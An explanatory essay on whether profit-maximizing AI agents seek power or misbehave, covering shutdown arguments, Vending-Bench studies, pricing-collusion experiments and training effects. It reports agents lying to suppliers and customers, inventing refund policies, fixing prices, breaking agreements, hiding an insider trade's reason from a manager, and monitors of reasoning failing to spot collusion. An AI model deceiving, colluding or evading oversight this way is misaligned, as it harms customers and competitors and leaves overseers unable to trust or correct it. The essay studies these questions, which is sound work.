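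Thorstad replies by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the AI can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three, the best reward is in Dreamland three times out of four. By the same counting argument, most AI systems would then choose Dreamland. A sensible AI would probably see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off. If so, we can't learn much about whether it would resist shutdown by counting states.

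Thorstad also doubts that advanced AI systems will misread their instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a question may not match what it does when carrying out a task.

These criticisms are less reassuring about an AI whose only goal is profit. Its desires are not random, since more money always improves its score. Thorstad would not rob a bank, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare, which a narrow objective leaves out. Gallow's point about costs still applies, because seeking power takes money and may fail. For such an AI, the disagreement about instrumental convergence mostly depends on the payoff test.

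Giving the AI a fixed target would weaken its reason to seek power but might not remove it. An AI that was already 99% sure of reaching the target could still use more resources to raise that to 99.9%.

### Preferences over actions

An agent can care about its actions as well as their results. A chess program that considers only legal moves can still play far better than any person, but it will never hack its opponent's computer, even if that would win the game.

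The owner of a fund could similarly have its AI work out which trade a pure profit-maximizer would make, then make that trade if it was legal and do nothing otherwise. This would keep most of the profit if those trades were usually legal.

A fine can fail to deter a patient agent. Suppose an illegal act would bring in $5 million a year forever and lead to a certain, immediate fine of $1 billion. The fine would deter an agent with a discount rate of 1%, for which the gains are worth $500 million, but not one with a rate of 0.4%, for which they are worth $1.25 billion. Under a rule that the AI never considers illegal acts, its discount rate makes no difference.

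Training an AI to follow a rule about actions is harder than training it to seek profit. A fund knows its profit every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The AI could also learn to satisfy whoever judges its actions without following the rule. A rule against illegal acts would not stop it from lobbying to change the law, or from paying someone else to do what it may not do itself, unless the rule covered that too.

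MONA, a training method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, tries to combine a short horizon with good long-term judgment. The AI learns from the immediate result of each step and an overseer's opinion of whether the step is a good idea, but not from later rewards. It therefore gains nothing in training from a harmful step that is rewarded only later, unless the overseer approves of the step. The AI can still make long-term investments, but only those the overseer can recognize as sensible.

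## What AI agents do when told to maximize profit

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write, for example by sending emails, placing orders and changing prices. Researchers have put such agents in charge of simulated businesses and told them to make as much money as possible. Many of the agents lied, refused refunds or agreed with competitors to keep prices high, but it is less clear whether this increased their profits.

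### A year in charge of a vending machine

Vending-Bench is a simulation from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business settings. An agent starts with $500 and a few snacks and drinks, and runs a vending business for a simulated year. It must find suppliers online, negotiate wholesale prices, set its own prices and answer complaints. The current version adds difficulties such as adversarial suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

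Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to study 20 commercial models, some working alone and some against rivals. Nobody told the agents to break rules or to follow them. *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, in the Harvard Gazette, reports that agents told customers defects were normal variation, invented company policies to avoid accepting returns, and fixed prices with competitors. Three formed a cartel, a group of sellers that keeps prices high together, and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. The cartel broke up when one member found another charging less than the agreed price, which it called a "declaration of war".

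The simulation also charged agents for the computing they used, so ignoring a refund request saved both the refund and the cost of considering it. Some agents weighed requests carefully at first but later dismissed most of them, often without any review.

The sums were fairly small. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average, according to Futurism. In its review of one year, the model listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and reported saving hundreds of dollars, according to Claude World. A saving of $400 would be 5% of an $8,000 balance.

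Lying to suppliers could bring a larger discount. Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got 40% off. But it had been buying from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. If units cost $1 each, the discount would save $200 on one order of 500. An agent that really bought 500 units a month from the supplier would save $2,400 in a year with the same discount, without lying.

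### How often the agents misled each other

The Harvard study gives examples of misconduct but does not measure how common it was. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, measured this in agents' emails, examining all 2,583 that agents sent each other in 20 year-long runs of the Arena, which involved 13 models.

A language model labelled an email "misaligned" if it contained a threat, a proposal to fix prices, manipulation or a false statement of fact. A separate program checked factual claims against the simulation's records. By this count, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, and every run contained some. When models from two other companies did the labelling, the rates were 11.5% and 10.4%.

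About two thirds of the misaligned emails were false statements of fact, and many of those may have been honest mistakes. The rate therefore depends heavily on whether they count:

| What counts as misaligned | Share of emails |
|---|---|
| Everything labelled as misaligned | 12.6% |
| The same, without false statements whose intent the reasoning did not confirm | 7.5% |
| The same, without any false statements of fact | 4.4% |

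Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the agents had deliberately chosen misconduct to maximize profit. Li and colleagues found evidence of intent for only some kinds of misconduct. They looked at summaries of the agents' reasoning just before each email. The summaries confirmed an intent to deceive for none of the 131 false statements they could check. For other kinds of misaligned email, such as price-fixing proposals, the summaries confirmed intent in 33 out of 87. Summaries can leave things out, so both figures are minimums.

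Carelessness explains some of the false statements. Agents could look up any past payment in their bank records, but they still made 137 false claims about payments. In 73% of those cases, the agent had read the records within the previous simulated day.

The agents did, however, act on some of their misaligned emails. When one promised a competitor money or goods, the sender delivered 57% of the time, compared with 32% for promises in ordinary emails. There were only 58 such promises, but the difference appeared in all four models that made enough of them to compare.

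Agents also tended to respond to misconduct with misconduct. If a competitor had recently sent an agent a misaligned email, the agent's next email to that competitor had 1.65 times the odds of being misaligned. That would raise a 10% chance to about 15.5%. Agents running out of stock also sent more misaligned emails, although this link was weaker when other models labelled the emails.

Misaligned emails became less common as the year went on. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a fixed scoring date can encourage cheating near the end. One possible reason for the decline is that agents tested their competitors early and then settled into a routine.

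### Whether the worst-behaved agents earned the most

The share of misaligned emails in the Arena ranged from 3.5% for the best-behaved model to 38.1% for the worst. Li and colleagues ranked 12 of the models by how much money they made when running the business alone, and found this ranking almost unrelated to their rates of misaligned emails. That is evidence against the idea that more capable models generally behave worse, but it is little help in judging whether a given lie was profitable.

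Andon Labs has published several comparisons of newer models:

| Results from 2026 | Behaved worse | Earned more |
|---|---|---|
| April: GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
| May: Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 |
| July: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |

In April, Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics, so an agent could evidently win without misconduct. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) takes this account from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and had an interest in the result, but he was citing Andon Labs' own findings.

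The May result suggests the opposite. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 was more honest than earlier models and earned less. It still joined price cartels, but less than they did. Honesty may not have caused the lower earnings. According to Backlist, a collection of social media posts, Anthropic's own report on the model attributed them partly to its weakness against hostile agents, which would hurt its earnings even if it cheated those agents too.

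Claude Fable 5, which Andon Labs tested in June, seems to have behaved badly without performing well. When it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, it was the only model to propose price fixing. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, by Andon Labs, reports that it also planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Yet Distill Intelligence says Fable 5 underperformed in Vending-Bench.

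In the July test, Opus 5 finished with a record average of $11,182 and invented bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The three models started coordinating their prices once they learned they would compete on the same San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

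Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, broke one, according to TechFeed's Japanese summary of a TechCrunch report. After abandoning one agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 did not disclose this for a week, during which both of Kimi K3's competitors undercut its prices. Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business without being asked, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Unlike Opus 4.6, it did not falsely promise customers refunds, but it ignored complaints that deserved one.

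These comparisons cannot show whether misconduct raises profit, because the models also differ in how well they negotiate, choose stock and set prices. A fairer test would be to run the same model many times, with and without a filter that blocks false claims and price-fixing proposals, and compare the profits. The difference would be a direct estimate of how much misconduct changed profit in that market.

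Twelve models ran the business both alone and against competitors in the Arena. On average, they ended with $3,076 alone and $1,447 in the Arena. The difference was larger than what they earned in the Arena, so an agent had a lot to gain from a cartel that worked.

### The standard pricing test

Economists have a simpler experiment for price fixing. Two agents sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. In every round, each agent sets a price without communicating with the other, then sees both prices and its own profit. The number of units that firm A sells follows a formula:

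> units sold by A = 100 × a ÷ (a + b + 1)

Here a = e<sup>(2 − A's price) ÷ 0.25</sup>, b is the same expression with B's price, and the 1 represents customers who buy from neither firm. If A raises its price, a falls, so some of A's customers switch to B and others buy from neither firm.

If each firm charges whatever earns it the most given the other's price, both end up at $1.473. This is the competitive price, at which neither can gain by changing its price alone. If one owner ran both firms, it would charge $1.925, the monopoly price. Researchers describe results between the two with a profit index:

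> profit index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 under full competition and 1 when the firms earn as much as a monopolist.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, final version 2026), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran this kind of test with GPT-4. They told the agents to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents kept prices well above the competitive level, and small differences in the wording of the instructions changed the prices considerably.

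Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, repeated the test with a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each pair of agents started near the competitive price and played 300 rounds:

| | Average price | Profit per firm per round | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $1.473 | $22.30 | 0 |
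| Agents told to maximize profit | $1.669 | $27.36 | 0.44 |
| Monopoly | $1.925 | $33.75 | 1 |

Customers paid 13% more than under competition, and each firm made 23% more profit. This is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. It is mostly legal, because competition law punishes agreements, and lawmakers have assumed that people find it hard to coordinate without them.

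### Monitoring, instructions and fines

Riemer and colleagues tried many ways of making the agents compete:

| Change to the instructions or the market | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Agents told that someone will monitor their prices | $1.62 | 0.28 |
| Agents told that someone will monitor their reasoning | $1.72 | 0.44 |
| Agents told that someone will monitor both | $1.57 | 0.28 |
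| Another agent fines them | $1.64 | 0.39 |
| Agents told to avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |

The warning about monitoring both prices and reasoning lowered the average price by about 10 cents, roughly half the drop that competition would have caused. Most of the other differences could be due to chance, since the results varied a lot between runs.

Telling the agents to avoid collusion produced the worst outcome for everyone. Customers paid nearly the monopoly price, but the firms' profits fell because the agents set prices that did not make sense even for a colluding firm. The researchers attributed this to the small model losing track of its task. The same instruction worked better with GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, so the result may be better evidence about the small model's limits than about collusion.

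The fines changed little, probably because they came to only a few percent of the firms' profit. Collusion raised each firm's profit by $5.06 a round, about 18% of the $27.36 it earned, so even an agent that weighed the fines perfectly would have kept its prices up. The agent that imposed the fines was another copy of the same small model, so a competent regulator might have done better.

Penalties can also backfire. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants for companies that had to follow environmental rules. The models frequently broke the rules when this saved money or when they were under social pressure, and stating the penalty could make this worse by turning a legal duty into a calculation. Suppose a supplier without the required certificate is $1,000 cheaper, and the company has a one in ten chance of a $5,000 fine for using it.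 An assistant told only that the law requires the certificate may comply, but one that is also told the size and odds of the fine can calculate that the expected penalty is $500, less than the $1,000 saved, and recommend breaking the law.

People can react the same way. In a 2000 study, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that parents in Israel collected their children late more often after day-care centres introduced a small fine for lateness, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. An agent with a narrow objective always treats a fine as a price, so a fine deters it only if the amount is high enough.

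An owner can instead remove the gain from a particular kind of deception. Suppose a vending business sells 100 faulty snacks a year at $2.50 each. An agent that can refuse refunds gains up to $250 a year by refusing them. If a warranty makes the payment system refund every faulty item automatically, the agent gains nothing by inventing a policy against refunds, and it has a reason to stop buying from the supplier of the faulty snacks. Dishonest customers could claim refunds for good snacks, so the owner would have to decide how much proof to require. Reputation scores work by reducing future sales, so they deter an agent only if later customers can see the score and the agent has enough sales left for the loss to outweigh the gain from deception.

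### Why reading an agent's reasoning may not help

Regulators may not be able to detect collusion by reading what an agent writes while it thinks. Riemer and colleagues altered the model's internal calculations to push it towards competition or collusion. The average price fell to $1.494, almost the competitive price, when they pushed it towards competition, and the profit index rose to 0.78 when they pushed it towards collusion. Seven language models then judged the written reasoning, including a copy of the model that wrote it, and none could tell the competitive agents from the colluding ones.

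Riemer and colleagues conclude that companies should have to get a pricing agent certified before using it, based on its behavior in realistic tests. One objection they answer is that simple simulations with two firms exaggerate the danger of collusion, because real markets have more competitors and changing demand. They reply that real markets also have stable competitors and predictable seasons, which make collusion easier. Another objection is that people may legally match a competitor's price, so it would be unfair to hold software to a stricter standard. They reply that the law tolerates tacit collusion on the assumption that people find it hard to achieve and sustain, which doesn't hold for AI agents.

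The second reply assumes that high prices in these tests result from collusion. A study that Hieu Tran and Hong Yu published later in 2026 gives reason to doubt this.

### High prices without a cartel

Every member of a cartel has a reason to cheat. In the pricing test, if both firms charge the monopoly price of $1.925, each earns $33.75 a round. If one firm drops its price to $1.66 for a round, it earns $41.17, a gain of $7.42, while the other earns $19.99. But if the other firm responds by competing in the next round, each earns $22.30, which is $11.45 less than the cheater would have earned at the monopoly price. The threat of this response keeps the firms from cheating. Without it, either firm could earn more by undercutting the other.

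Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that most earlier studies measured prices or profits and did not test for punishment. Fish and colleagues did look for it, partly by checking whether an agent's price followed its competitor's previous price. But prices can move together without any cartel, because the most profitable response to a competitor's price cut is usually a smaller cut. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent they had told to consider only its profit in the current round, which therefore had no reason to punish anyone.

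In their own method, they copy a simulated market mid-run. In one copy, they force an agent to cut its price by 10% for one round. In the other, the run continues unchanged. Both copies use the same random numbers as far as the software allows, so any difference in how the competitor behaves is a response to the cut. If both firms were charging $1.81 and one drops to $1.63, a competitor that also goes to $1.63 in the next round has matched the cut in full. A firm maximizing only its current profit would match a bit more than a third of the cut.

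Tran and Yu tested nine language models in the pricing game this way, without any extra training. Only GPT-5.2 clearly punished cheating. It matched the price cut in full, but its prices reached cartel-like levels in just two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly higher than under competition. Most of the other models that charged high prices followed a simple rule. Many changed their behaviour when the researchers restated the same prices in a currency worth a tenth as much, which should make no difference to a firm.

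Here too, the agents' writing was a poor guide to what they did. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. Other models mentioned price wars in up to 16% of responses but never started one.

Something similar can happen in financial markets. *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes a Wharton study in which simulated trading agents, simple programs that learned by trial and error, learned to fix prices. Traders who know an asset's true value can make more money as a group if each trades cautiously, because large orders move the price against everyone. According to Tran and Yu, such programs often become cautious by mistake. A program tries a large order, loses money because of random price movements, and stops trying large orders even though they would be profitable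 on average. In Tran and Yu's version, two such programs earned most of what a cartel would have earned. When the researchers forced either program to trade more aggressively, the trade was profitable and the other program did not react.

A high price harms customers equally whether or not firms enforce it, but enforcement matters to anyone trying to lower the price. If no one enforces it, the price should collapse as soon as one firm starts competing, so a regulator could help a new competitor enter the market. In an enforced cartel, the members would respond to the newcomer by cutting prices until it gave in or left.

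### What reinforcement learning taught the agents

Reinforcement learning is a training method that makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Tran and Yu used it to train small language models in the pricing game, with profit as the reward. Before training, their main model charged far more than a monopolist would and earned only 13% of the competitive profit. What it learned depended on the competitor it trained against:

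| Competitor during training | What the agent learned | Profit when two copies compete | Response to a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Charge cost plus a fixed amount | About the competitive level | None |
| One that copies the agent's last price | Charge twice the cost | 1.50 times the competitive level | None |
| One that often undercuts | Charge twice the cost, but match any cut | 1.49 times the competitive level | Matches it in full |

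The agent in the second row had learned that cutting its price led its competitor to lower its own, so it never cut. But its competitor in training had never cut first either, so the agent never learned how to respond to being undercut. When two copies of it competed, either one could have made more money by undercutting the other. The agents in the third row, unlike those in the second, punished undercutting, but they earned almost exactly as much, and an outsider who looked only at prices and profits could not have told the two pairs apart.

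Even that pair did not form a strong cartel. A 10% price cut lost money in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. The agents had learned to match cuts because this earned more against the competitor they trained with. Matching enforced a cartel only as a side effect when they met their own copies, as might happen if competing companies bought the same pricing software.

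The agents never discovered the best response to a cheating competitor, a short, costly price war that would have deterred further cheating. They hardly ever tried one, so training had almost nothing to reward. When the researchers forced an agent to respond to cheating with a price war one time in ten, it learned to start price wars itself, but in most runs only in situations like the forced ones. Simple trial-and-error programs, which try every price, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, though they needed about 30 times as much practice.

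These findings suggest that an AI trained on profit won't necessarily find the most profitable harmful strategy, because it has to stumble on it first. That may be a weak protection, since larger models try a wider range of actions and can reason their way to a plan they have never practised. Tran and Yu trained only small models, though untrained models up to about 50 times the size of their main one also seldom tried a price war.

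Training can also teach models to deceive when deception increases sales. Batu El and James Zou (2025) trained small language models to write messages that appealed to simulated audiences. In their sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing. In an election task, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. El and Zou had instructed the models to stick to the truth in both tasks, but the training rewarded only success with the audience, so a misleading message that worked was rewarded as much as an honest one.

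### What these experiments leave out

The harm in these tests is small. A cheated customer loses the price of a snack, and the most successful agent made about $10,700 in a year. The simulation gave Opus 5 no way to earn more by damaging the whole simulated economy. None of the agents could bet against a company's shares, bribe an official or spread a rumour of war. The results therefore provide no evidence of how an agent would act if it could earn billions by causing harm.

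The tests also lack the penalties that real companies face. A company that fixes prices risks large fines, claims for damages and, in some countries, prison for its managers. In Vending-Bench Arena, an agent shuts down if it fails to pay its $2 daily fee for ten days in a row, but no court punishes it for forming a cartel. An agent that cheats under those conditions might stop if it expected a heavy fine, but the tests don't show that it would.

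An earlier experiment more closely resembled an AI managing a fund. In 2023, researchers at Apollo Research, a safety organization, had GPT-4 act as a stock trader for a struggling company. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger and had been told that management disapproved of trading on such tips. It usually made the trade anyway, then usually hid the real reason from its manager. It did so less often when the researchers removed the pressure to perform well. The illegal trade was profitable and easy because the model only had to buy shares, whereas an AI trying to profit from a war would first have to bring one about.

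Agents may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, and Andon Labs published its vending results five days later. TechFeed reported that Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, argued against taking comfort in the idea that a model misbehaves only because it knows it is in a simulation. People can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably do the same. A model that recognizes a safety test may also behave better in it than it would in actual use.

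Andon Labs has begun to run real businesses with AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents hire staff, manage supply chains and pass government labour inspections. It also reported that the company's first AI-run vending machine, in Anthropic's office, did so well that Petersson doubts humans could do much better. These businesses may eventually provide better evidence on whether misconduct is profitable, because real customers can complain in public and employees can go to court.

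The experiments mostly show what models choose, which can differ from what is profitable. GPT-5.5 won without cheating, so a model may cheat when it has no need to. Such a model may have learned to cheat from the many accounts of unscrupulous business practices in its training data, or it may have lost track of the facts, like the agents that misreported their own payments. A model may also turn down something profitable because its developer trained it to be honest. That restraint comes from the model's training rather than the profit goal, so it may disappear if an owner gives the same goal to another model or trains the model further on profit alone.
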